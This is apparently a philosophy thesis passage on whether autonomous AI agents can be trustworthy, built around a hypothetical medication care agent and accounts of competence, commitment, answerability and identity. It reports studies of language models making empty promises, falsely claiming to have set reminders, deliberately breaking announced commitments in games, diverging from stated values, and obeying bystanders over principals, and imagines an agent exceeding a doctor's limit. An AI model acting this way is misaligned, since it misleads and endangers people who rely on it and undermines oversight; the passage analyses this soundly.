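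In a later paper, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what they call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer uses to describe it. Suppose Ruth tells the care agent that she sleeps late on Sundays, and it then gives her Sunday dose an hour later each week. Ruth would say that the agent has changed its rules, while its makers would say that it has stored a line of text, which the same program reads every week. Nobody would describe the dispenser as adaptable.

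Floridi and Sanders also use levels of abstraction to define a morality that does not require a mind. An observer chooses what to measure and sets a threshold. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The agent needs no feelings, free will or responsibility, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too. For the care agent, the threshold could be the doctor's two-hour limit on moving a dose.

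Such a threshold is a poor substitute for trustworthiness. If the agent moved just one dose by two hours and five minutes in ten years of service, it would count as evil, but on Simion and Kelp's account it would still be very trustworthy about timing. A threshold also gives Ruth no claim on the agent, since an observer could set one for a machine that nobody depends on.

In the 2001 paper, Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to pets, which can do all sorts of harm but aren't responsible for it because they lack the intelligence, intentionality and freedom that responsibility requires. Bryson (2026) makes a related point in *Limits of Autonomy* about parrots, which maintain large societies of their own and take part morally in human households, but will never take part in human law. She holds that the moral agents of a society assign responsibility to each other, and that responsibility,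 like trust, implies a relationship between peers. A parrot already has more functional autonomy than most machines, so if Bryson is right, giving the care agent more of it would not be enough to make it something Ruth can trust.

### Agents that change their own rules

If a machine is not responsible for what it does, its makers may be, but Floridi and Sanders think this depends on whether the machine is autonomous. They treat a heteronomous agent, such as pollution, as an extension of the people who cause it, so those people are responsible. They compare the makers of autonomous agents to parents, who may share the blame for what a child does but do not normally take on the child's guilt.

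Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, reject this conclusion. They describe an artificial agent as controlled by a table that lists what it will do next in each state and for each input. The table may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. They also separate the user's view of the agent from the designer's. If the table is unmodifiable, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being that a user could miss. Such an agent is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can rewrite its whole table, and can learn and have intentions in a technical sense, the designer still has a strong moral responsibility.

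I think they are right, because the comparison with parents fails in an important way. Unlike parents, who cannot choose whether their child will be able to form new habits, a company can choose whether to sell an agent that rewrites its own rules, and it can usually withdraw the agent if the rewriting goes badly.

Self-modification can also make test results out of date. Suppose the makers test the care agent on thousands of invented prescriptions in March. If its table is fixed, the same agent is looking after Ruth in June. If it can rewrite the table, it may have changed so much by June that good results from March no longer apply. Ruth's own experience with the agent can become outdated in the same way. People change too, but software can go from careful to careless overnight, which a pharmacist seldom does.

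An agent built on a language model complicates this picture. Its makers may leave the trained model as it was in March while the agent's stored notes about Ruth grow, the doctor's surgery sends a new instruction, and the pharmacy connects the agent to a different ordering system. All of these affect what the agent does next, so its table can change even when the model is fixed. The agent can therefore drift away from the one its makers tested without altering its own code.

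### Moor's four levels

The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification that depends on how ethics enters into a machine's working. Formosa and Ryan explain his four levels with these examples:

1. An ethical-impact agent is any machine that can have ethically significant consequences. A kettle is one, because it can burn your hand.
2. An implicit ethical agent behaves ethically because its makers built it to, without representing any ethical principle. A cash machine pays out the right amount, which is what honesty would require, but considerations of honesty play no part in how it works.
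3. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules or values and works out from them what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves and then calculates a good one. A driverless car would be a crude example if it counted the pedestrians in each lane before an unavoidable crash and swerved towards the fewest, because its program said that maximising happiness is right.
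4. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human being is one.

Formosa and Ryan think the word "agent" makes little sense for a kettle. They also divide explicit agents by scope. MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors on ethical questions, works only in medicine. A machine at the other end of the range would be able to handle almost any moral situation, including unfamiliar ones. It would do everything a full ethical agent does, but without consciousness.

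Ruth's dispenser is an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine. Its fixed schedule protects her from a double dose, but nothing in the dispenser represents her welfare. The care agent looks more like an explicit one, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about where explicit agency begins. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that applies the rules of war to an autonomous weapon. Formosa and Ryan list it among the early candidates for explicit ethical agency, but *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) gives it as an example of an implicit agent.

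They would probably demote the pedestrian-counting car as well. In their view, a machine that picks the action with the highest number is not reasoning about ethics, even if the numbers stand for happiness. Otherwise a pocket calculator might count as reasoning about ethics too, since one could describe it as maximising the value of correct arithmetic. A person who tries to apply utilitarian principles but always gets the sums wrong is still an explicit utilitarian, because she is doing the reasoning herself.

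Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want a test that an outside observer can use, since the inner workings of many machines are too complex to read. By "ethical" they mean living up to a set of normative expectations, so their distinction carries over easily to Walker's account of trust. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. It counts as an explicit agent in a particular choice if two conditions hold:

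- The theory that best predicts its behaviour, though only partly, marks some of its options as ethical.
- Nobody can guarantee that it will take one of those options.

They imagine a robotic floor cleaner whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. If the robot has no way of taking toddlers into account, it should carry a warning, and people should supervise it. If it pushes a child anyway, it has only followed its program, and any blame belongs to the developers or the parents. They then imagine a better robot that generally avoids such accidents by weighing the consequences of its movements. If that robot pushes a toddler, they say, it has done something wrong unless it has a good excuse.

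Under this test, if engineers proved that the better robot would never push anyone, it would stop being an explicit agent with regard to toddlers, even though the robot itself hadn't changed. This is awkward because whether an agent reasons about ethics shouldn't depend on how much other people can prove about it.

### Tavani's levels of trust

In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, Tavani (2015) uses Moor's classification to refine the model that he and Buechner built from their five conditions. He argues that people can trust artificial agents at four levels, which loosely correspond to Moor's four kinds of agent. The levels reflect three variables: the agent's degree of autonomy, the human's degree of risk or vulnerability, and whether the two interact directly or indirectly.

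Ruth's cases show how each variable can change while the others stay the same. If the care agent only drafted orders for her doctor to approve, it would be less autonomous. If her dispenser held vitamins instead of heart pills, she would be less vulnerable to the same device. She deals with her care agent directly, but the wholesaler's agent affects her only through whether her tablets arrive on time.

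The variables can vary independently. The dispenser has hardly any autonomy, yet Ruth's life may depend on it, whereas a program that chooses her music might have a great deal of autonomy but could do her little harm. Moor's levels don't determine which of the two requires more trust, so the correspondence must be loose.

Two of the variables concern Ruth's situation and her relation to the agent more than the agent itself. They help show how much she risks by trusting it, but high stakes do not make it deserve her trust. The levels also do not remove the difficulty about responsibility. A kettle is not responsible for anything, so if the model's conditions apply in full, nobody can trust a kettle even at the lowest level.

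### Whether a trustworthy agent must be able to betray

Ruth's dispenser can jam, but it cannot decide to withhold a pill. Her care agent can break its rule by moving a dose three hours when the doctor allows only two. It seems perverse to count the care agent as the better candidate for trustworthiness, since one would expect Ruth to prefer the machine that can't break its rule.

There are good reasons to accept the perverse-sounding answer, since trust usually leaves the trustee some discretion. Suppose a pharmacy keeps its morphine in a safe. If an assistant has never had the combination, his never having stolen any is no evidence of his honesty. If a colleague has had the combination for twenty years and never taken any, that is some evidence of hers. Similarly, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that a toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, not attempted murder. If such a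 failure doesn't reflect on the toaster's character, neither does working safely.

An agent that can break a rule may serve the rule's purpose better. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe a vehicle that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. People who want it to do that must accept that it can break the rule. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that most important norms are too vague and too sensitive to context to be turned into a list of forbidden movements. "Look after Ruth's medicines responsibly" is a norm of this kind.

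On the other hand, some of the most trustworthy people seem unable to betray anyone. If Ruth's oldest friend says she could never read Ruth's private letters, and means it, her inability is a reason to trust her. Simion and Kelp's account also supports this. It would be odd if an agent became more trustworthy as its disposition to meet its obligations grew stronger, but stopped being trustworthy when that disposition reached its maximum strength.

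The two sides have different kinds of inability in mind. The friend has the letters within reach and knows how to open them, but her regard for Ruth stops her. The assistant without the combination may have no such scruple, but a steel door stops him. Trustworthiness is compatible with the friend's inability because it comes from her own attitudes, whereas the steel door makes the assistant's attitudes irrelevant. So a trustworthy agent must have the option of failing the truster, but there need not be any real chance that it will do so.

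The care agent has both kinds of limit. Suppose the pharmacy's software rejects any order for a drug that is not on Ruth's prescription. The agent then can't get her a new drug, so its clean record on new drugs is like the assistant's record with the morphine. But the software lets it cancel an order, and only its training keeps it from doing so. If it asks the doctor about the useless tablet instead of cancelling it, that is some evidence about the agent itself.

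The makers' role in training does not seem enough to make it another steel door, because the friend's parents also helped shape her scruples, and nobody thinks less of her for that. A sceptic could better reply that the friend endorses her scruples and could defend them as her own, which is what moral autonomy adds. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats free choice as one of two capacities that moral agency requires, and holds that something whose behaviour is directly caused by something else has not chosen it freely. An agent that lacks this capacity could break its rules but could not betray anyone. Trustworthiness in the full sense therefore requires the option of failing the truster, but having that option does not make a machine answerable for taking it.

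This gives designers no reason to add temptations. Ruth is better off if the care agent cannot send her medical records to advertisers, just as the pharmacy is better off with a safe. Each such restriction reduces the number of matters on which people have to ask whether the agent is trustworthy.

### Where language-model agents belong

The dispenser fits easily into Moor's scheme, but the care agent does not. The care agent can state the doctor's limits, explain why a patient should consent to a change, and apply both to a new case, though its designers could have built it without any ethical vocabulary. These abilities look like explicit ethical agency. They also extend beyond one subject, since the model that discusses Ruth's tablets can also discuss her will or a quarrel with her neighbour.

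On Moor's definition, an explicit agent must represent ethical considerations and act on them. An agent that talks fluently about consent may not meet this definition, because it might produce the explanation after some other process had already fixed the decision. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem by judging the agent from the outside. The agent is explicit in a set of choices if "it keeps to the doctor's limits and asks when it is unsure" predicts those choices better than any rival theory, and nobody can guarantee that it will always behave that way.

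Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore are more sceptical. In *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, they argue that current AI systems, however sophisticated, lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because these systems "operate within rigid boundaries". This is true of the dispenser, but it is less convincing for an agent that can find Ruth a pharmacy in a strange town, unless "genuine" autonomy means something closer to the moral kind. A boundary alone can't rule out autonomy, since Ruth's doctor also works within strict limits on what she may prescribe.

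Nothing described so far shows that the care agent has the consciousness or free will of a full ethical agent. Which lower level it belongs to depends on what Ruth expects of it. It is an implicit agent about new drugs, because the pharmacy's software blocks them, and arguably an explicit one about cancelling a tablet, because only its own working prevents that. If the battery in the tablet computer it runs on overheats and burns her hand, it is only an ethical-impact agent in that respect, like the kettle. The supply network as a whole is also only an ethical-impact agent. It can leave her without medicine for four days, but no rule about her welfare governs it, even if each firm has built some safeguards into its own agent.

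## Which conditions of trustworthiness an autonomous agent could meet

Whether the care agent could be trustworthy depends on what trustworthiness requires, so Ruth can't settle the question just by knowing which of Moor's levels the agent belongs to. The main proposed conditions are competence, responsiveness to the people who count on the agent, keeping commitments, answerability, and remaining the same agent over time. An agent meets a condition in outward behaviour if it acts as a trustee who met that condition would act. It meets the condition in substance if it also has what the condition is about, such as a reason, a commitment or a self. The two are the same for competence but may differ greatly for answerability.

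### Competence and knowing one's limits

Almost every account of trustworthiness requires competence. A well-meaning but clumsy surgeon, for example, should not be trusted to operate. If the care agent orders the right tablets nearly every time, it is competent at ordering tablets, whatever goes on inside it. Both simple and functionally autonomous agents can therefore meet this condition in substance.

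However, an average can hide a weakness. Suppose the care agent gets 99 per cent of orders right when Ruth is at home but only 80 per cent when she is travelling, and she is travelling for one order in twenty. Its overall score is about 98 per cent, but Ruth would be wrong to rely on it for her tablets during a trip.

A trustee can make up for some weaknesses by knowing about them. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 medical decisions a year. One would get 30 wrong, but it refers the 100 decisions it is least sure of to a doctor, who catches the 25 errors among them, so five errors reach patients. The other gets only 20 wrong but never refers anything, so all 20 reach patients. The less accurate agent is safer, though the doctor has to review about two decisions a week. An agent that referred everything would make no errors of its own, but it would be useless because the doctor would still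 have to make every decision.

The kind of self-monitoring Dorsch and Deroy describe would be enough for this, and it doesn't require consciousness. The dispenser has no such monitoring, since it releases wrong tablets exactly as it releases right ones. The care agent may have it for some matters but not others. For instance, it might estimate fairly well how likely an order is to be right but misjudge what it will be able to do tomorrow.

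### Responding to the fact that someone is counting on you

A competent trustee may not bother to help. Affective accounts therefore require goodwill, but Karen Jones came to prefer a more specific condition. On her later account, B is trustworthy for A in some area if B is competent there and would treat A's counting on her as a compelling reason to do what A is counting on her to do. B doesn't have to like A. Jones adds that, to place their trust well, people also want those they can count on to make themselves known.

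Jones thinks that the responsiveness condition excludes machines. One reply is that it excludes them only because it addresses a human weakness. People can have a skill and decline to use it, so we need some assurance that they will use it. A machine, according to this reply, has no such choice. We can then drop responsiveness and call a machine trustworthy if it is reliably competent, meaning that it does its job well and continues to do so when conditions change. We could then judge a taxi driver and a driverless taxi by the same standard.

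Jones has an independent reason for the condition, despite the reply's charge that she builds her conclusion into her definition. She thinks we have the concept of trustworthiness to pick out and encourage a particular way people respond to each other's dependence. A taxi that drives equally well whether or not anyone is counting on it does not respond to anyone's dependence.

The reply also assumes that machines can't withhold their competence. That is true of the dispenser, but an agent that decides what to do next can neglect something it could have done well. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that twenty models from ten providers had similar preferences among tasks when they had to carry out the ones they chose. This shows that they aren't indifferent between tasks, though not that they do unwelcome tasks badly, so it matters whether Ruth's dependence on the care agent affects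 what it chooses.

Suppose the agent also looks after a man who takes the same tablets and has as few left as Ruth, but whose daughter checks his supply every evening. The courier has room for one more parcel tonight. The two patients would tie if the agent ranked them only by how many tablets they had left. If it sends Ruth's parcel because she has nobody else to count on, it is responding to her dependence. If her dependence regularly changes what the agent does, in new and familiar situations, and outweighs any commission its maker could earn, it works as a compelling reason would. The agent may feel nothing, but Jones's condition includes nothing about feelings. Someone who thinks only a being with understanding can act for reasons will still call this outward behaviour.

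Asking the agent what it values is a poor way to find out. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated and revealed preferences. A language model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are those that its decisions in concrete cases imply. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank values by each measure. The researchers obtained the stated ranking by asking each model which of two values should take precedence, wording the question in five ways. They obtained the revealed ranking by giving each model dilemmas and counting how often it chose actions based on one value over actions based on others. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other, was −0.115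 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These two models' statements about their values therefore did not predict their choices. The models may still have had values, because their choices were more consistent than their statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's choices scored 0.762 and its statements 0.550, while GPT-4o's choices scored 0.692 and its statements 0.629. Many people would also struggle to say, without further details, whether honesty should take precedence over care, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences often diverge from their behaviour too. Both models are now old, and choosing an action in a written dilemma is not the same as carrying it out. But the result is a good reason not to accept a care agent's statement that it puts patients first as evidence that it meets Jones's condition.

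### Keeping commitments

A condition that does not depend on motives looks easier for a machine to meet. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley argues that trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Her chapter *Trustworthiness* explains that this requires caution in taking on commitments and diligence in fulfilling them. Someone who makes very few promises but keeps them all can be trustworthy.

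People can take on commitments without making a formal promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. I may rely on the extra food, but I don't trust him to provide it. But suppose we often eat together, and he tells me what he plans to bring tomorrow and I say how much I'm looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing and I go hungry, I can reasonably expect an apology. By this standard, an ordinary conversation could commit the care agent, if anything can. For example, Ruth might mention that she will be at her sister's on Friday, and the agent might reply that it will have her tablets sent there.

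Some language models are bad at the caution this requires. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. They gave 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four small models that anyone can download and run. When the models had no tools and no information about their situation, they failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, making an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and falsely claiming to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent of its responses. It usually declined openly or told users another way to get what they wanted.

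These figures are approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own. It was stricter than human annotators, but even on the most lenient reading of their disagreements, the small models failed in at least 31.5 per cent of cases. The researchers wrote templates for about half of the requests, and the failure rate was lower, at 26.2 per cent, for requests adapted from voice-assistant commands.

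Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failure rate to 14.8 per cent. Even then, they didn't use it for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, compared with 1.2 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. When Ruth reads "I'll remind you at nine", she can't tell whether the agent has set a reminder or only promised one.

Tang and colleagues also told the models never to promise an action they had not scheduled. Failures fell by 40.6 percentage points for models without tools, but refusals of requests that could have been met rose by 8.8 points for models with a scheduler. These refusals break no promises, but they can still count against the agent on Hawley's account, which also recognises meta-commitments. These are commitments to take on further commitments, and people acquire them through friendship or work. If the care agent's role includes reminding Ruth about her tablets, it fails her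 by refusing to set reminders.

Another remedy was to check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones. This reduced the failure rate slightly more, by 42.5 points for models without tools. For models with a scheduler, it raised the rate of needless refusals by only 0.8 points. The rewritten replies were more honest, but rewriting never made a model set the reminder.

Caution also protects a trustee from other people's assumptions. In a blog post that shares the title of her book *How To Be Trustworthy* (2020), Hawley writes that trust can be an uninvited burden, and that people who resist it get an unfair reputation for being untrustworthy. Ruth might begin to count on her care agent to notice if she has a stroke. If the agent never committed to doing that, and has told her so, missing the stroke would not make it untrustworthy.

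Diligence is harder to study, because a test must give the agent a commitment it can keep and a reason to break it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used games to do this. In one, each of five players has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one player announces a full contribution but keeps everything, that player ends up with 11 and the others with 6 each. Across six games, nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average.

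That is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers assigned the announcements to the models, covering every possible combination, and told the models to maximise their payoffs. Some departures also harmed nobody. In another game, for example, every player has announced that she will go to a bar that is miserable when crowded. A player who stays at home instead is better off, and nobody else is worse off. The rate is more informative for cases where a model could gain only at the group's expense. The models took those opportunities 38.4 per cent of the time on average.

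Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned commitments would probably break their own too. But people feel less bound by statements that someone else wrote for them. When most models went against what they had announced, their reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise, as one would expect if they never regarded the promise as theirs. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, which may also explain this.

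*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, recorded each agent's private plan before its announcement. Three models played six games over ten rounds. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 per cent of the departures from the announcements were already in the private plan, so the agents had not simply changed their plans afterwards. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

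Whether these agents failed Hawley's condition depends on whether an announcement in such a game counts as a commitment. A poker player who lies about her cards breaks no commitment, and some of the models seem to have treated announcements as bluffs while others treated them as binding. The experiments therefore don't show that models break promises to the people they serve, but they do show that models often don't do what they said they would when their instructions reward something else. That is worrying for Ruth if her care agent's maker has told it to maximise commissions.

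An agent also has to remember what it has committed itself to. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested whether six models narrating interactive stories stayed consistent with what they had already established. The best, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of only 42 per cent after 20 turns, and the models failed mainly by contradicting established facts. These commitments were made within fiction, but an agent that lost track of which tablets Ruth had already received would fail her in a similar way.

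Ruth can also release the agent from its promise about Friday, but her neighbour can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that agents in group chats often get this wrong. Smaller models kept promises even after the right person had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Nearly all obeyed when a bystander reinstated a promise. Stating the rule corrected some errors, and a record of each promise's current state corrected others. The agent could keep this record itself.

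These findings concern how well agents keep commitments and don't establish whether agents can have any. If a commitment is a public undertaking that others may rely on, the agent's reply about Friday is one, and the agent can meet Hawley's condition in substance by sending the tablets. If only a being that can owe something can make a commitment, the firm has made this one through its agent. The firm's involvement doesn't settle which view is right, because a shop assistant's promise to a customer can commit both the shop and the assistant.

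### Answering for what one does

An agent is answerable only if it can respond to a demand for justification and people can properly demand one from it. The care agent can meet much of the first condition. If Ruth asks why it moved her dose by three hours, it can explain, admit that it exceeded the doctor's limit, restore the schedule and act differently next time. But it must report what actually led to the decision, because if it only makes up a plausible story afterwards, it is answering only in its outward behaviour.

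Deborah Johnson argues that people cannot properly hold a machine responsible, however well it responds. As Tollon explains in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Johnson grants that computer systems have a kind of intentionality, because people design them to achieve certain outcomes. But this intentionality comes entirely from the systems' designers and users. Only people have the original kind, which is found in mental states such as beliefs and desires, and responsibility belongs with people. A machine can contribute to a morally significant act but can't be a moral agent. Johnson and Keith Miller compare a traffic officer with a traffic light. Both direct traffic, but we don't judge them morally in the same way, so doing the same job is not enough for the same moral standing.

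This seems right about traffic lights and Ruth's dispenser. It is less convincing about the care agent, because Johnson claims that the intentions of designers and users fully determine what such systems do. When the agent cancelled the useless tablet, it did something the doctor had forbidden and its makers had never considered. The training they gave it may have caused the cancellation without anyone intending it, but people's characters also have causes they didn't choose.

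Johnson could answer that people can nevertheless choose freely how to act. She and Merel Noorman hold that it makes no sense to set rules for how something ought to behave unless it has that capacity. Tollon objects that this brings the dispute about free will into the debate about machines. We would first have to establish that humans have such freedom. Philosophers have not managed to do that, yet people hold each other answerable every day.

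In his paper on artificial agency and consciousness, Kenneth Himma argues that every requirement of moral agency, including free choice, presupposes consciousness, the capacity for experiences such as pain. If he is right, a machine can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious, wherever its intentions come from. The view is attractive because it seems pointless to blame something that can't mind being blamed.

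Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can reply to both arguments. On their view, an agent understands a complaint if the complaint affects what it says and does in the right ways. Blame also has a function, since people use it to let someone know they did wrong and to prompt them to repair the damage and do better. If Ruth's complaint has these effects on the care agent, a functionalist can say that she is holding it to account, not just adjusting it. Brennan Jacoby takes a similar position in Appraise Network's interview *Navigating trust in AI* (2024). He thinks AI could be trustworthy or untrustworthy if it learned social norms well enough to become a responsible member of the moral community.

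This reply is stronger against Johnson than against Himma, because it explains how an agent's responses could be its own even though other people built it. But someone who has been wronged often wants the offender to regret the wrong as well as put it right. If regret requires experience, an agent without experience can only say that it regrets the wrong. Learning a community's norms is not enough either, because a spy can master them without accepting any. The care agent could therefore meet the first half of the condition in substance, by giving its real reasons and acting on complaints. Whether Ruth can properly demand this of the agent itself remains open as long as philosophers disagree about consciousness. In any case, she will need a firm that is answerable for the agent, since the agent can't pay her compensation.

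### Remaining the same agent

Ruth can hold the agent to its promise about Friday only if the agent running on Friday is, in the relevant sense, the same one that made the promise. In *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, Buechner raises this issue by adding self-trust to the model's five conditions. A must satisfy the same conditions towards herself, which includes holding her future self to doing things and being responsible for doing them. He argues that someone who can't trust herself to take the steps she has planned could not trust anyone else to take steps either.

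He also argues from the example of a student who applies a rule of logic correctly without knowing why it works. An expert who watches her has good reason to accept her conclusions, but she has no good reason to accept them herself. If a teacher offers to explain the rule, she must decide whether to trust the teacher, and she can do that reasonably only if she already trusts her own judgement.

These arguments are about the truster, but Buechner regards trust as reciprocal, with normative expectations on both sides. A trustee that makes promises also seems to need something like self-trust, because it relies on its later self to keep them.

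Buechner thinks that self-trust requires a substantial self, meaning something that persists through all of a person's physical and mental changes. Derek Parfit denied that such a self exists and held that a person's survival consists in memories and other psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. Buechner objects that it would be unwise for me to trust my future self if it might have hardly any connection to me. He adds that, if Parfit were right, only convention would determine whether a machine repaired after a breakdown was still the same agent, and he doubts that anyone could justifiably hold an agent to anything on that basis. He says it is an open question whether a machine could have a substantial self, but conjectures that having the concept of one may be enough.

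Buechner's conclusion seems too strong. Even if Parfit is right about people, they still make and keep promises. Conventions can also support normative expectations. When two companies merge, the law determines which debts the new company takes over, and its creditors can properly demand payment. Buechner himself accepts that passengers can resent an airline for poor service, although an airline's identity over time is surely a matter of law.

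Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a criterion for the identity of AI systems over time that does not require a self. Drawing partly on Hawley, he treats a system's trustworthiness as its ability to keep certain commitments, such as staying more than 90 per cent accurate. These commitments make up the system's trustworthiness profile, and a function τ measures how well the system is keeping them. The system at time t₁ is the same as the system at time t₂ if and only if it has the same technical function, the same profile and the same level of trustworthiness, so that τ(t₁) = τ(t₂).

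In his simplest example, τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 below that. A system whose accuracy rises from 93 to 95 per cent after retraining is still the same system, but if its accuracy falls to 85 per cent, a different system has replaced it. If two hospitals buy copies of a program that finds small fractures in X-rays, and only one retrains its copy carefully, they no longer have the same system once the copies' levels of trustworthiness differ.

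This criterion tracks something that users care about, but it gives odd results. If a system stops existing when it becomes less trustworthy, then strictly speaking no system ever becomes less trustworthy. The maker of a bad update could say that the agent Ruth complains about is a new one that never promised her anything. Two parcel-sorting machines that run different models also count as the same system as long as they score equally, which Ferrario admits their managers would find hard to accept. Nor can Ruth use the criterion to decide whether to go on trusting her agent after an update, because she would need to know how trustworthy the new version is before she could know whether it was still the same agent.

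It may be better to ask separately what happens to the agent's commitments and what happens to the evidence about it. Ruth trusts a pharmacist she has known for twenty years because of what she has seen of him and what he has committed to do for her. With a person, the evidence and the commitments usually continue to apply together, but with software one can apply without the other.

Suppose the maker replaces the care agent's language model on Wednesday night. The new version should still send Ruth's tablets to her sister's on Friday, and it can if the agent's notes survive the update. But a year of good deliveries is now weaker evidence of what the agent will do, because the new model may behave differently.

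If the maker instead copies the agent for Ruth's neighbour, the copy will at first behave much as Ruth's agent would, so her experience is good evidence about it. But the copy has made no promises to the neighbour, and it need not keep those the original made to Ruth. The evidence will weaken as the two agents collect different notes or receive different updates, as with the two hospitals. If Ruth's agent misreads a rare combination of drugs, the neighbour's probably will too, so one agent's failure gives the users of every copy a reason to doubt their own.

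None of this requires a substantial self. An agent can carry its commitments through an update if it keeps a record of them and someone has made clear that the new version must honour them. The table below compares how far the dispenser and the care agent could meet each condition.

| Condition | Pill dispenser | Care agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | In substance, for its fixed schedule | In substance, though perhaps not in unfamiliar situations |
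| Knowing its limits | No | In substance for some matters, but it may misjudge what it can do later |
| Responsiveness | No: it works the same way whether or not anyone is counting on it | In outward behaviour, and in substance if whatever works as a reason is a reason |
| Keeping commitments | No: only its maker undertakes anything | In outward behaviour, and in substance if a public undertaking is enough for a commitment |
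| Answerability | No | It can respond to complaints, but whether people can properly blame it remains open |
| Persistence | In substance, as long as repairs leave its working unchanged | Its commitments can survive an update, but its record becomes weaker evidence |

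## What evidence could show that an agent is trustworthy

Ruth and her doctor need evidence of whether her care agent meets the conditions for trustworthiness. Evidence about its behaviour can show whether it does what a trustworthy agent would do, although it will not settle whether a machine can have obligations to anyone. The most obvious evidence of this kind is the agent's record.

### Success ratios and e-trust

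*Modelling trust in artificial agents* (Taddeo, 2010) bases its account of trust on records of past performance. It deals with e-trust, meaning trust in digital settings, and in particular between artificial agents that have no mental states and always choose their best option. Before relying on another agent, such an agent divides the other's successes at similar goals by its attempts and compares the ratio with a threshold. Suppose a pharmacy's agent uses a threshold of 0.95, and a wholesaler's agent has delivered 97 of its last 100 orders on time. The wholesaler's agent counts as trustworthy for punctual delivery because its ratio, 0.97, is above the threshold.

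The designer can set the threshold, or the agents can work it out from the average performance in the system. It must be high enough that delegating a task is a better choice than doing it oneself. The ratio applies to only one kind of goal, because an agent that is good at collecting data about a customer's purchases may be bad at protecting the customer's privacy. Agents with no relevant record can still deal with each other. Taddeo compares them to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who had to interact for a while before they could trust each other.

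Taddeo defines e-trust as a second-order property, meaning a property of a relation. If A buys goods g from B, the purchase is a first-order relation, P(A, B, g), and e-trust is a property of that relation, T(P(A, B, g)). E-trust saves A work, because A neither does B's part nor supervises it. Taddeo argues that if trust were a relation T(A, B) between the two agents, a buyer who trusted an eBay seller would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronaut. This is a good objection to two-place trust, but the usual three-place formula, in which A trusts B to do X, also avoids the problem. Her definition is more useful for drawing attention to the work that trust saves the truster.

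Taddeo measures the level of e-trust by the resources the truster saves. If x is the share of its resources that the truster uses on the task, the level is y = (1 − 2x)³. The level is 1, the maximum, if the truster uses none of its resources, 0 (neutral) if it uses half, and −1 (complete distrust) if it uses all of them. She allows other odd powers for friendlier or more dangerous settings. The equation doesn't include the trustee's record, so it measures how much one agent trusts another, not whether the other deserves that trust.

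Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, add that the truster should weigh the benefit of a success, the harm of a failure and the cost of checking, as well as the probability of success. Suppose a check costs c and always prevents a failure that would cost h. If the trustee succeeds with probability p, skipping the check saves money on average when (1 − p)h is less than c, or when p is above 1 − c/h. This threshold is 0.95 if a failure costs 20 times as much as a check, and 0.999 if it costs 1,000 times as much. The wholesaler's 97 deliveries in 100 might therefore be good enough for vitamins but not for heart pills.

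Alberto Giubilini objects, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, that comparing a ratio with a threshold is not trust. He says that in Holton's climbing example, a climber could calculate whether the rope will bear his weight, and perhaps whether his partner is strong enough to hold him, but not whether the partner will be willing to. This underrates track records, since nobody should rely on a partner who has already let go of three climbers. But Giubilini is right that a ratio is not enough, because it doesn't show why an agent succeeded. The wholesaler's agent, for example, may have been punctual only because the stock never ran low.

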